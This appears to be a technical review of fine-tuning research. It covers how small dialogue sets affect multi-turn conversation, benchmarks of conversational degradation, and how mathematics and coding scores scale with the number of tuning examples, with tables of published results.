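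The two models also received the same prompts only at the start. In the time-machine conversations, the user's first three messages were identical. The user then asked one model to describe the Moon landing and asked the other about aliens. This is unavoidable in a live conversation, where people react to what they have just read, but it means the two models faced different tasks. A poor reply can lead the user to make a complaint that is harder to satisfy than the original request, or to ask for something simpler.

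Researchers can prevent this by keeping the earlier turns the same for every model. The benchmark *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) does this with assistant replies written by another model, and judges only the final reply. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it cannot show how a model copes with its own mistakes, which was a large part of LIMA's trouble. Live conversations are a more realistic test, but more of them are needed to make up for the extra variation.

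The team held one conversation per prompt with each model, so luck in sampling may also have affected the results. The two models answered even the first time-machine question differently, before the dialogue data had much chance to help. One chose Apollo 11, which led to an essay that was easy to pad with facts, while the other chose ancient Egypt, which offered an obvious adventure. Several conversations from each starting point would have shown how often the original model recovered and the new one slipped.

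The conversations were also short, averaging 4.2 exchanges with the original model and 4.6 with the new one. That is enough to catch a failure to rewrite an essay, but too few to show whether a model still follows a condition the user set 15 messages earlier. The team cut training texts off at 2,048 tokens, which four or five full replies could fill, so the 30 dialogues could not have trained the model on anything longer.

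### Were the dialogues responsible?

The 30 dialogues gave the second model examples of conversation, but they also gave it 30 more examples overall, all of which the team had written or edited with care. It came from a separate training run, too. Zhou and colleagues did not train a third model on the original 1,000 examples plus 30 new single-turn ones of similar quality and length, which would have helped to separate these effects.

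Their other results make it unlikely that 30 single-turn examples would have helped as much. When they trained a smaller model on sixteen times as many Stack Exchange answers, its average score did not improve. That experiment measured only first replies, though, and better first replies could improve a conversation because later replies would have fewer mistakes to build on.

No published study appears to have replicated the 30-dialogue result. Later research uses much larger sets. *ConsistentChat* (2025) compared its own dialogue data with samples of about 15,000 dialogues from each of several other datasets. In *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026), Li, Zhang and Ye selected 10,000 dialogues at a time to train models that were already instruction-tuned.

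Their study suggests that the team's editing mattered. They had GPT-4o rate replies from a collection of banking conversations and from Alpaca, a set of single-turn examples. The banking replies scored lower for helpfulness, relevance and clarity. Many of the conversations drifted from the user's original request or ended in long small talk. Thirty dialogues taken unedited from such a source might have repaired much less.

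Graf and colleagues came closest to running the missing control, although they used over 300 times as many dialogues and started from a model that was already an assistant. They continued the SFT of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, with 10,000 synthetic conversations of up to eight user turns. They then repeated the training with the same conversations cut to at most four turns, two turns, or a single turn with no dialogue.

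They scored final replies by two win rates, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The first compares the reply with GPT-4's answer to the same request asked on its own. The second compares it with the tested model's own answer to that request asked on its own, so 50% would mean the model did equally well in both settings.

| Added training data | Against GPT-4 | Against itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 30.1% |
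| Conversations cut to one turn | 16.9% | 40.2% |
| Cut to at most two turns | 20.7% | 43.5% |
| Cut to at most four turns | 21.3% | 41.8% |
| Up to eight turns | 20.7% | 41.9% |

The one-turn version produced about two thirds of the two-turn version's gain on the first measure and three quarters on the second, so comparing only the first and last rows would wrongly credit the whole improvement to dialogue. The second turn still seemed to help, but later turns made little difference. Graf and colleagues trained and tested each version only once, so gaps of a point or two may be noise. The two-turn data also contained more text than the one-turn data.

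Part of the one-turn gain probably came from the quality of the new replies, which GPT-4.1 and a larger Qwen model wrote. Ten thousand such replies can change how a 7-billion-parameter model answers almost anything, but thirty dialogues could hardly change LIMA that broadly. LIMA's most visible fault was also specific to conversation, so most of its improvement probably came from seeing dialogues, though the exact share is unknown without the control.

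## Does more data fix later turns, or must it be dialogue data?

More single-turn examples can improve replies in later turns if a developer trains the model on them. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared SFT with in-context learning, which puts examples ahead of the user's message and leaves the weights unchanged. For both methods they used SkillMix, a set of 4,000 single-turn exchanges written by GPT-4 Turbo. They tested the base models Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 scoring each reply from 1 to 10.

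The team fine-tuned Mistral and Llama on sets of 3 to 4,000 examples. A prompt has room for far fewer, so they put at most 50 examples in the prompt for Mistral and 250 for Llama. On first replies, Mistral did about equally well with either method up to 50 examples, while Llama did better with 3 to 30 examples in the prompt than with fine-tuning on the same number.

Fine-tuning on more examples raised the score on second replies, and with all 4,000 examples Mistral came close to its developer's own chat version, which scored 7.21. Adding more in-context examples lowered the score, until the models did worse than with no examples at all. SkillMix contains no second turns, so the fine-tuned models must have carried over something from opening replies, perhaps a general tendency to answer what the user asks.

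### Why examples in a prompt can hurt

Zhao and colleagues think that a prompt with only single-turn examples leads the model to keep answering in that style. The layout of the prompt probably makes this worse. They started from URIAL, an existing prompt with a set of rules and three examples on unrelated subjects (renewable energy, Natalia's hair clips and how to deep-fry a turkey). The user's first message and the reply join this list as a fourth exchange, and the pattern suggests that the next query will also change the subject. SFT creates no such list, because each training example is a separate text.

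The URIAL prompt also lowered the scores of Mistral's chat version, which could already converse, from 7.92 to 7.58 on the first turn and from 7.18 to 6.48 on the second. With URIAL, an untuned version of GPT-4, a much stronger base model, scored 7.96 on the first turn but only 5.04 on the second. The released GPT-4 scored 9.03 on the second turn.

The team then had GPT-4o extend some examples with a follow-up question and an answer. The second-turn scores were:

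| Examples in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 5.68 |
| Three single-turn (URIAL) | 5.31 | 5.55 |
| The same three, extended to two turns | 6.44 | 5.68 |
| URIAL plus three two-turn examples | 6.43 to 6.71 | 5.88 to 6.31 |
| URIAL plus six two-turn examples | 6.26 to 6.33 | 5.78 to 5.89 |

Three two-turn examples raised Llama's score by more than a point, and six gave no further gain. The best result closed a little over half the gap to Llama's official chat version, which scored 7.73. Mistral gained less. With three two-turn examples, both models scored higher when a line in the prompt separated the single-turn examples from the two-turn ones, as one would expect if the models had trouble telling where one conversation ended and the next began.

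These examples did not change the weights, so the Llama base model was already able to handle a follow-up better than it did by default. Zhou and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from LIMA's thirty dialogues.

SFT changes a model's output more deeply than a prompt does. Zhao and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the next token x, this is

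Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

which is zero when the distributions are identical. They gave the Mistral base model and its adapted versions the same 25 SkillMix responses, token by token, and compared the predictions. With URIAL in the prompt, predictions differed from the base model's for only the first few tokens of a response and then almost matched them. After SFT on just three examples they stayed different throughout, and 4,000 examples moved them further.

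In-context examples therefore seem mainly to set how a reply opens, after which the text already written guides the rest. SFT changes predictions everywhere, so some of its effect can reach situations the examples never covered, such as a second turn. The measurement can't show whether it helps there, because all 25 responses came from single-turn exchanges.

A second-turn MT-Bench score is also an imprecise measure of conversational ability, because a model that reasons better will usually score higher on both turns, and a good first answer makes the follow-up easier. Zhao and colleagues never fine-tuned on dialogues, so their experiment doesn't show how much dialogues would have helped.

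### The same request, alone and in conversation

Graf and colleagues designed TurnWise to separate conversational ability from general ability. They take a request from AlpacaEval and put related user messages in front of it to make a conversation of up to eight user turns. In one example, the user asks about memorable game-winning plays in sports, then asks the model to describe the last seconds of a championship game as a commentator would.

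GPT-4.1 judges two of the tested model's replies to the same request, one given at the end of a conversation and one given to the request alone. It compares each with GPT-4's reply to the request alone. Only the earlier messages differ between the two comparisons, so a lower win rate in conversation points to them as the cause. The conversations contain at most about 4,700 tokens, so difficulties with very long texts don't affect the result.

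Olmo 3 7B did poorly on this test even after SFT on its developers' large, mostly single-turn instruction mixture. Its win rate was 23.9% for standalone replies and 10.0% for replies in conversation. The table shows the results after Graf and colleagues added synthetic conversations, either through further SFT or as part of preference tuning. "Against itself" again compares the model's reply in conversation with its own standalone reply.

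| Training | In conversation | Alone | Against itself | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the original mixture | 10.0 | 23.9 | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| Further SFT on 10,000 conversations | 24.1 | 25.1 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| Preference tuning, single-turn pairs only | 37.4 | 42.8 | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| Preference tuning with 10,000 conversations added | 39.1 | 43.8 | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
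| Preference tuning with 20,000 conversations added | 43.4 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Further SFT on conversations nearly removed the difference between the two settings, but it lowered the model's scores on IFEval and MMLU by about five points each. Dialogue itself doesn't explain the drop, because the model scored even lower, 73.0 on IFEval and 59.7 on MMLU, when the team cut the conversations to a single turn. Graf and colleagues suspect the drop came from flaws in the synthetic replies, which SFT trains a model to reproduce. Preference tuning relies more on the contrast between a better and a worse reply, and it avoided most of the loss.

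Preference tuning on single-turn pairs alone raised the win rate in conversation from 10.0% to 37.4%, a larger gain than from SFT on 10,000 conversations. The comparison of the model with itself improved much less, from 30.1% to 35.0%, and adding conversations raised that figure to between 41% and 44%. Single-turn data can thus improve a model's replies in every setting, but dialogue data does more to reduce how much worse they get in conversation.

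But the difference between the two settings can shrink without the model getting better in conversation. When Graf and colleagues added conversations cut to one turn in one version of preference tuning, the model scored 38.6% in conversation and 50.1% alone. With the full conversations, it scored 38.7% and 44.9%. The difference shrank from 11.5 points to 6.2 almost entirely because the model did worse alone.

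The 10,000 conversations also resembled the test. To make each conversation, the team took a prompt from Olmo 3's SFT data, had GPT-4.1 write paraphrases of it or related questions, and stacked these in front of the original. They also tried mixing in "self-talk", in which a language model plays a user who amends an instruction, asks for clarification or builds on the last reply. Self-talk is closer to what LIMA lacked, but the mixture reached 20.7% in conversation, compared with 24.1% for stacked prompts alone. TurnWise also consists of stacked requests, so this result doesn't show that stacked prompts are better preparation for real users.

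Every message in TurnWise makes sense by itself, so a model can ignore the earlier conversation and still answer the final request well. TurnWise therefore measures how much earlier text distracts a model. It does not test whether a model can revise an earlier answer, which LIMA failed to do.

Distraction also affects models with far more tuning. GPT-5 Chat's win rate was 83.5% in conversation and 88.5% standalone, and its replies in conversation beat its own standalone replies only 40.2% of the time. Of the ten chat models that Graf and colleagues tested, only Qwen 3 8B did better in conversation in that direct comparison, at 53.2%.

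### When a message depends on earlier ones

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) argue that "episodic" tests, in which each turn could be graded in isolation, overestimate conversational ability. For their own test, they split instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces and had GPT-4o mini play a user who revealed at most one piece per message.

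In one GSM8K problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, and supplies the details later. A model that knows the rate and the target but not the melting might answer three hours. When the user then mentions the melting, the model has to drop that answer and work out the correct one, five hours.

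"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on 600 instructions for six tasks, including Python functions, database queries and arithmetic, and ran every conversation ten times. Scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model received it all at once. When all the pieces were put into one message as a bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the new wording explains little of the loss. GPT-4.1 and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B kept almost the same share of their scores in conversation, 61.8% and 62.5%. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction over just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

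Laban and colleagues define a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its scores over the ten runs, and its unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still solve the problem on a good run, but good and bad runs of the same conversation differed by about 50 points. LIMA's test had only one conversation per prompt, so it could not measure this variation.

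Laban and colleagues trace the failures to several behaviors. Models answer before they have enough information, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own wrong answers, which get longer as the conversation continues. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. LIMA repeatedly copies its first answer, which looks like a cruder case of the same reliance on earlier answers.

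#### Is the user's meaning the problem?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different explanation of these results. They think the models can do the tasks but misread what the user wants. If C is the conversation so far, I is the user's intention and R is the reply, they write

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) P(I | C),

with the sum taken over possible intentions. The factor P(R | I) is the model's ability to carry out a clear request, and P(I | C) is its ability to work out the request from the conversation. Users leave things out, so even a perfect reader may be unable to identify the intention. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models or better training alone cannot solve the problem. They propose a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction, guided by lessons from the user's past successful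 and failed exchanges.

The equation assumes that once the intention is clear, the rest of the conversation no longer affects the reply. Laban and colleagues' results count against this. Adding a last message that restated everything the user had said raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 93.0 when it had the full instruction from the start. The simulated user had revealed every piece of the instruction by the end of a full conversation, so nothing essential was missing. About half of the loss remained even after the restatement, presumably because the model's earlier attempts were still in the conversation.

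Results from newer models make it harder still to believe that training cannot help. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, simulate users who reveal details gradually, change details they gave earlier, or switch from one task to a related one. The conversation always ends at the original benchmark question, so the original answer key still applies. GPT 5.5 had the following accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems:

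| Conversation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole problem in one message | 99.0% |
| Two details revealed later | 96.0% |
| Two details changed | 97.0% |
| Two switches of task | 87.5% |
| Two of each | 80.5% |

GPT 5.5 scored three points lower when it received problems a piece at a time. In Laban and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 scored 21 points lower on problems from the same benchmark. Their conversations usually split problems into more pieces, so the comparison is loose, but splitting them across just two messages was enough to lower GPT-4o's performance.

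Switching tasks is harder, partly because models lose track of the current request. Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 at the end of each turn what the user now wanted. A judge accepted 98% of its descriptions when the user had revealed two details and 82% when the user had switched tasks twice. Telling the model the correct request at every turn reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it. On a test of database queries with task switches, it raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the same queries were given in a single message.

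Losses in other kinds of work vary widely. With all six changes, GPT 5.5 fell from 65% to 57% on web research and from 86% to 80% on software repair, a difference of three problems on a test of only 50. DeepSeek V3.2 lost more than half its accuracy on web research but none on software repair. GPT 5.1 scored zero on software repair in conversation, largely because it used up its tool calls searching through files.

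### Editing an earlier answer is still the weak point

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the requests LIMA failed on. It tests whether a model keeps to an instruction from the first message, uses personal details the user mentioned earlier, revises a text through several versions, and stays consistent with its own replies without simply agreeing with the user. Leading models had near-perfect scores on older multi-turn benchmarks, but the best model on *MultiChallenge*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 41.4%.

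The low scores are partly due to selection, since annotators kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models failed it, according to Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard. The grading is also stricter than in the LIMA study. Annotators write a yes-or-no question for each conversation, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts, and a model judge uses it to grade the final reply. Model judges agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time with these questions and 36% without them.

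By April 2026, Muse Spark led the leaderboard with 75.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 71.4%. Scale Labs had changed the judge and revised 54 tasks by then, so these scores are not directly comparable with the original 41.4%. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, scored 39.4% on the updated leaderboard, which suggests a large improvement within about a year.

The improvement is uneven. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) reports that the best model passed 82% of the conversations that depend on remembering details about the user. On revising a text through several versions, the best score was 57.5% and the average was about 38.5%. LIMA was given this kind of revision task when its user asked for a new version of the Moon essay.

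None of these tests included a model tuned on a small dataset, so they can be compared with LIMA only indirectly. Models with extensive tuning also lose quality over several turns, so such a loss doesn't prove that a model had too few tuning examples. LIMA stood out because it failed at a simple request, turning its own short answer into a story, whereas the newer tests rely on scattered details, repeated changes of task or conversations selected for their difficulty.

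### Choosing and building dialogues

Among datasets of similar size, the kind of dialogue makes a large difference. *ConsistentChat* fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on several dialogue collections and had two model judges rate how consistent its replies were. The scores below are averages across both judges and two tests.

| Training dialogues | Consistency |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.87 |
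| LMSYS-Chat, real conversations with many chatbots | 5.48 |
| ShareGPT, conversations that ChatGPT users shared | 6.52 |
| ChatAlpaca, simulated by GPT-3.5 | 6.64 |
| UltraChat, synthetic | 6.67 |
| ConsistentChat, synthetic | 6.93 |

These collections differ in subject, length and the quality of the assistant's replies, so consistency is only one possible reason for the ranking. In a more informative comparison, the team fine-tuned the same base model separately on three sets of about 10,000 ShareGPT dialogues, one with high consistency, one with low consistency and one chosen at random. The high-consistency set gave the best results on both consistency and general conversational ability.

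To build its own dialogues, the team first chose one of nine purposes for each conversation, such as solving a problem or teaching a subject, and a path for it to follow. Qwen-2.5-72B then wrote all of the user's messages, and afterwards a model wrote all the replies in one pass. This keeps the conversation on topic, but the simulated user can't react to a bad answer the way people did in the LIMA test. Qwen-2.5-72B was also one of the two judges, so it may have favoured dialogues it had helped to write.

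Li and colleagues asked whether training on 10,000 well-chosen dialogues could work better than training on a whole collection. They started with Baize, which has 54,456 general dialogues. Their method groups dialogues by what users ask, then picks representative ones from each group while avoiding near-duplicates. It then favours dialogues in which the replies stick to the people and things the user mentioned, add something new, and take the form the question calls for, such as steps for a repair problem.

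They used the selected dialogues to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already tuned for chat, and GPT-4o scored its replies out of ten:

| Training | MT-Eval | ConsistentChat | TopDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 8.04 | 8.11 | 7.12 |
| All 54,456 dialogues | 8.09 | 8.42 | 6.61 |
| 10,000 at random | 8.00 | 8.46 | 6.58 |
| 10,000 selected | 8.16 | 8.52 | 7.12 |

Training on a random 10,000 dialogues worked about as well as training on the full collection, which was more than five times as large. On TopDial, where the assistant must steer a conversation towards a goal, training on everything made the model worse, and careful selection only returned it to its original score. Even with selection, Qwen3-8B fell from 7.71 to 7.32 on the same test. The gains on the other tests were small, though the advantage over rival selection methods was larger after the tenth turn than in the first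 three.

Li and colleagues also swapped neighbouring exchanges in the selected dialogues to test how much the order of the turns mattered. Their score for how well the people and things mentioned carry through from turn to turn fell only from 0.599 to 0.596, and from 0.614 to 0.602 among the fifth of dialogues that depended most on their history. By this measure, many of the exchanges could be reordered with little harm. A collection of 10,000 dialogues may therefore give a model much less practice in using or revising an earlier answer than its size suggests.

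## How do mathematics and coding improve as examples are added?

Thirty dialogues changed how LIMA conversed, but improving at mathematics and coding usually takes far more examples. *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compares these abilities. The researchers tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on a mathematics, code or chat dataset, using 1/256, 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 or all of it.

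The mathematics set, GSM8K RFT, has about 110,000 solutions to GSM8K's 7,500 training questions. Its creators used rejection sampling: they had a model write many solutions and kept only the correct ones. The code set, Code Alpaca, has about 20,000 programming instructions with answers, and the chat set is ShareGPT. The table shows how many examples each fraction contains and the scores of the 7B and 33B models. The GSM8K and HumanEval scores are percentages, and MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

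| Fraction | Maths examples | GSM8K, 7B / 33B | Code examples | HumanEval, 7B / 33B | Chat examples | MT-Bench, 7B / 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 430 | 12.7 / 29.2 | 78 | 5.5 / 14.0 | 336 | 4.00 / 2.30 |
| 1/64 | 1,720 | 22.7 / 44.6 | 312 | 9.1 / 18.6 | 1,344 | 5.11 / 5.99 |
| 1/16 | 6,883 | 35.9 / 54.6 | 1,251 | 12.2 / 22.0 | 5,378 | 5.61 / 6.17 |
| 1/4 | 27,535 | 43.4 / 56.1 | 5,005 | 11.6 / 25.6 | 21,515 | 5.85 / 6.66 |
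| All | 110,142 | 49.1 / 57.9 | 20,022 | 18.4 / 26.8 | 86,060 | 5.88 / 6.63 |

Chat scores jumped between 336 and 1,344 examples and then rose slowly. The 33B model gained 3.69 points from that increase and only 0.64 from the next 85,000 examples. Dong and colleagues took this as support for LIMA's claim that about a thousand examples are enough for general chat.

Mathematics scores improved with each increase in the number of examples. With 1,720 examples, the 7B model solved less than half as many GSM8K problems as it did with the full set. The 33B model needed less data: it reached 54.6% with 6,883 examples, and training on sixteen times as many examples added only 3.3 points.

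This gain was mostly on problems like the training questions, which closely resemble GSM8K's test questions. Dong and colleagues also tested the 7B model on 500 problems from MATH, a harder high-school benchmark. Its GSM8K score nearly quadrupled between the smallest and largest training sets, but its MATH score rose only from 2.0% to 4.4%, or from 10 problems to 22.

#### Coding and the 78 examples

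Dong and colleagues describe the coding results as irregular in the two smaller models and roughly log-linear at 33B, meaning that each fourfold increase in data adds a similar number of points. The 33B model's successive gains were 4.6, 3.4, 3.7 and 1.2 points. The irregularity at 7B is easy to overstate, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and the drop from 12.2% to 11.6% is a difference of one problem.

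The code data also matches its test less closely than the mathematics data does. Code Alpaca's instructions differ from HumanEval's function-completion tasks, and Dong and colleagues suggest that only the largest model could carry over what the two have in common. The slower progress in coding could therefore be due as much to the dataset as to coding itself.

The 7B model scored 5.5% after training on 78 code examples, lower than after training only on chat (10.4%) or only on mathematics (6.7%). Dong and colleagues suspect that the small amount of unfamiliar code disrupted what the model had learned in pretraining. That is possible, but they don't report the untuned model's score, and the gap between 5.5% and 10.4% is only eight problems.

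Some of the poor results in the smallest runs, for chat as well as code, may come from too few training steps rather than too little data. Every run lasted three epochs, so smaller datasets also meant fewer weight updates. The paper gives the batch size as 16 in one place and 128 in another, which means 15 or 3 updates for 78 examples. LIMA's training lasted up to 15 epochs.

### Can a small chat set be combined with a large task set?

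A developer who likes LIMA's recipe could keep the small chat set and add mathematics and code. Dong and colleagues tested this with LLaMA 7B. They combined 1/64 of ShareGPT, which they describe as about 1,500 examples, with growing amounts of mathematics and code data, then repeated the experiment with all of ShareGPT. In the table, the first score in each pair comes from the small chat set and the second from the full one.

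| Maths and code examples added | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 508 | 18.3 / 16.5 | 10.4 / 9.1 | 5.12 / 5.82 |
| 2,032 | 26.2 / 25.2 | 12.2 / 12.2 | 5.12 / 5.84 |
| 8,134 | 33.8 / 33.2 | 12.2 / 11.6 | 5.17 / 5.76 |
| 32,540 | 43.3 / 41.3 | 12.2 / 11.0 | 5.07 / 5.81 |
| 130,164 | 47.7 / 47.5 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 5.09 / 5.76 |

Even when mathematics and code examples outnumbered the small chat set almost a hundred to one, the chat score stayed near the 5.11 that the model got from the same amount of chat data alone. Mathematics improved about as much as it did with the full chat set. The extra 85,000 chat examples added about 0.7 points on MT-Bench and almost nothing on the other two tests.

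The chat score fell to 4.69 with only 336 chat examples and all the mathematics and code, so the thousand or so chat examples seem to be needed. But ShareGPT's data differs from LIMA's, since many ShareGPT conversations have several turns and some are about code.

Combining datasets reduced coding scores when there was a lot of data. The 33B model scored 26.8% on HumanEval after training on all the code data alone, but 18.9% after training on all three datasets together. The drop seems to come partly from chat conversations that contain code or mathematics in a different style. When Dong and colleagues removed these conversations from ShareGPT, the 7B model's HumanEval score after training on the full mixture rose from 14.6% to 17.7%.

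When the 7B model was trained on mathematics and code first and chat afterwards, it scored 32.6% on GSM8K, compared with 47.5% when it was trained on everything together. Mixing 508 mathematics and code examples into the chat stage raised the score to 41.9%. A few hundred examples teach this model little arithmetic on their own, but they can apparently help it retain what it learned from a hundred thousand earlier ones.

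### What does ten times more data buy?

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* fits a formula to how performance improves as examples are added. The team tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models for mathematics, coding, multi-hop questions and following instructions, using 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples of each task and stopping earlier if the data ran out. They trained on up to 7,500 GSM8K examples for mathematics and up to 10,000 examples from StarCoder Self-Align, a synthetic dataset, for coding. They tested coding on HumanEval+, which has the same problems as HumanEval but checks each one with an average of about 775 tests.

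They found that accuracy P grows with the number of examples D as a power law,

P = aD^(1/b),

where a and b depend on the model and the task. Multiplying D by ten multiplies P by 10^(1/b), whatever the starting point. For Llama-3 8B on mathematics, b is 7.66, so ten times more data multiplies accuracy by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. On HumanEval+, b is 23.43 and the factor is only 1.10. The coefficients in the paper's appendix give these predictions:

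| Model and task | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Effect of ten times more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, mathematics | 35.5% | 48.0% | × 1.35 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 20.6% | 32.7% | × 1.59 |
| Llama-2 7B, mathematics | 9.8% | 14.9% | × 1.52 |
| Llama-3 8B, HumanEval+ | 33.0% | 36.4% | × 1.10 |
| Mistral 7B, HumanEval+ | 22.3% | 25.4% | × 1.14 |
| Llama-2 7B, HumanEval+ | 7.5% | 10.4% | × 1.38 |

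The factors by which coding scores improve differ mainly because the models start from different scores. All three models gain about three points, or five HumanEval+ problems. The two stronger models gain about 12 points in mathematics.

On these curves, doubling Llama-3 8B's accuracy takes 2^b times as much data, which is about 200 times for mathematics and 11 million times for coding. The slope also depends on the examples, so the coding curve is not enough to conclude that coding barely responds to tuning. Ten times as much data from Conifer, whose prompts contain many explicit constraints, multiplied Llama-3 8B's IFEval score by 1.21, while ten times as much from Dolly, a set of plainer questions, multiplied it by 1.12. A code dataset closer to HumanEval+ might have given a steeper curve.

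A better base model can replace a lot of tuning data. On the fitted mathematics curves, Llama-3 70B does about as well with 100 examples as Llama-3 8B does with 2,500.

#### Where the law must fail

A power law has no upper limit, so it eventually gives impossible accuracies above 100%. On mathematics, the curve for Llama-3 8B would pass 100% at about 278,000 examples. The curve for Llama-3 70B would do so at about 30,000, only four times as many as the team had, so actual accuracy has to fall below the curve soon after the last measurement. The formula is also wrong when there are no examples, because it gives zero accuracy although an untuned model can solve some problems.

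Each curve is fitted to only a handful of dataset sizes, and a different formula, such as one that adds a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in examples, might fit about as well. The coefficients aren't very stable either. A second fit for Llama-3 8B on mathematics, made when comparing model sizes, gives a b of 7.28 instead of 7.66. The formula is a reasonable summary of the results between 100 and 10,000 examples, but a poor guide to what a much larger mixture would achieve.

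The multi-hop results are the least certain, because the team held out only 100 questions for testing. At an accuracy of 36%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, which is larger than many of the changes in accuracy from one dataset size to the next. The mathematics test, GSM8K, is much larger, but its questions may have leaked into pretraining data. The team therefore also tested the tuned Llama-3 8B models on GSM1k, a private set of similar problems, and found a similar trend.

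*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended the range by tuning a 1-billion-parameter model on 50,000 to 400,000 mathematics examples. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH kept rising, but each addition helped less. Scores on other kinds of reasoning, including predicting what a short program does, fluctuated and sometimes fell. Adding mathematics examples is therefore an unreliable way to improve coding.

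### Are the extra examples teaching format or reasoning?

A model could gain accuracy just by learning to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* tests this by analyzing errors on mathematics and multi-hop questions. The team collected wrong answers from the base models Llama-3 8B and 70B, and from versions tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples or the full training set. GPT-4o then checked each wrong answer separately for format errors, reasoning errors and, in mathematics, arithmetic errors, so one answer could have several kinds.

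In mathematics, the correct format was an explanation, followed by four hash signs and the final answer. A hundred examples removed most of the format errors, and adding more had little further effect on them. But reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew. The team concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis describes style well but does not explain the gains in reasoning.

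The team also reports that reasoning errors follow the total number of mistakes more closely than format errors do. For Llama-3 8B, the r² values (the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line accounts for using the other) are:

| Type of error | Mathematics | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Format | 0.93 | 0.83 |

This is weak evidence, especially for mathematics, where 0.93 is also very high. The analysis covers only four versions of the model, and any two quantities that mostly fall from one version to the next will be strongly correlated. GPT-4o also looked for reasoning errors only in answers that were already wrong, so if most wrong answers contain faulty reasoning, the two counts will be nearly the same.

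The timing of the errors is better evidence. If format errors are almost gone after 100 examples but the model keeps making fewer mistakes, better formatting cannot explain the later gains. Format here means only following a layout. Models may also learn habits the format check doesn't measure, such as dividing a problem into smaller steps or writing out every calculation. These habits could help a model use reasoning it already had, and the team accepts that tuning may have taught the models to apply their reasoning effectively.

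*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) supports that possibility. It measures how hard a task is for a given model by the length of the shortest program that makes the model reach a target score. Programs of a few kilobytes, about as long as one or two of LIMA's examples, were enough to get strong results in mathematical reasoning from pretrained models. Such a small program can hold very little mathematics, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. Thousands of examples may be necessary to find the right adjustment even if the adjustment is small. But pretrained models often needed much larger programs, of megabytes or even gigabytes, to reach strong performance.

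Pretraining can matter more than the number of tuning examples. Qi and colleagues used SFT to tune several versions of their 1-billion-parameter model on the same 100,000 mathematics examples. The version with no additional pretraining on mathematical text solved 6.0% of the problems in a cleaned-up version of GSM8K. A version pretrained on another 42 billion tokens of mathematics and 8 billion of general text solved 21.0%.

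Careful selection makes up for only some of the lack of data. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) compares models tuned on different sets of about 1,000 worked solutions. On hard mathematics questions, a model tuned on a random set scored 28.4%, and one tuned on solutions to problems resembling the test questions scored 33.6%. Going from 1,000 examples to 2,000 added 7 points, more than the 5.2 gained from selection, even though the selection used knowledge of the test.

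### How many code examples are enough?

The error analysis did not cover coding, so it cannot show how much of the HumanEval+ improvement comes from format. Later studies of code SFT cover a wider range of dataset sizes but reach different conclusions about how much data is enough.

Lyu, Huang and Xia (2025), in *Efficient Code LLM Training via Distribution-Consistent and Diversity-Aware Data Selection*, fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-Base-6.7B, a base model trained largely on code, on sets of 5,000 to 25,000 Python exercises and on the full collection of 92,000. To select each smaller set, they turned each instruction into a vector and looked for exercises that together resembled the full collection without being too similar to one another.

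| Training data | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 47.6 | 39.6 | 72.0 |
| 10,000 at random | 64.6 | 61.0 | 74.3 |
| 10,000 selected | 69.5 | 63.4 | 77.2 |
| All 92,000 | 67.1 | not reported | 74.9 |

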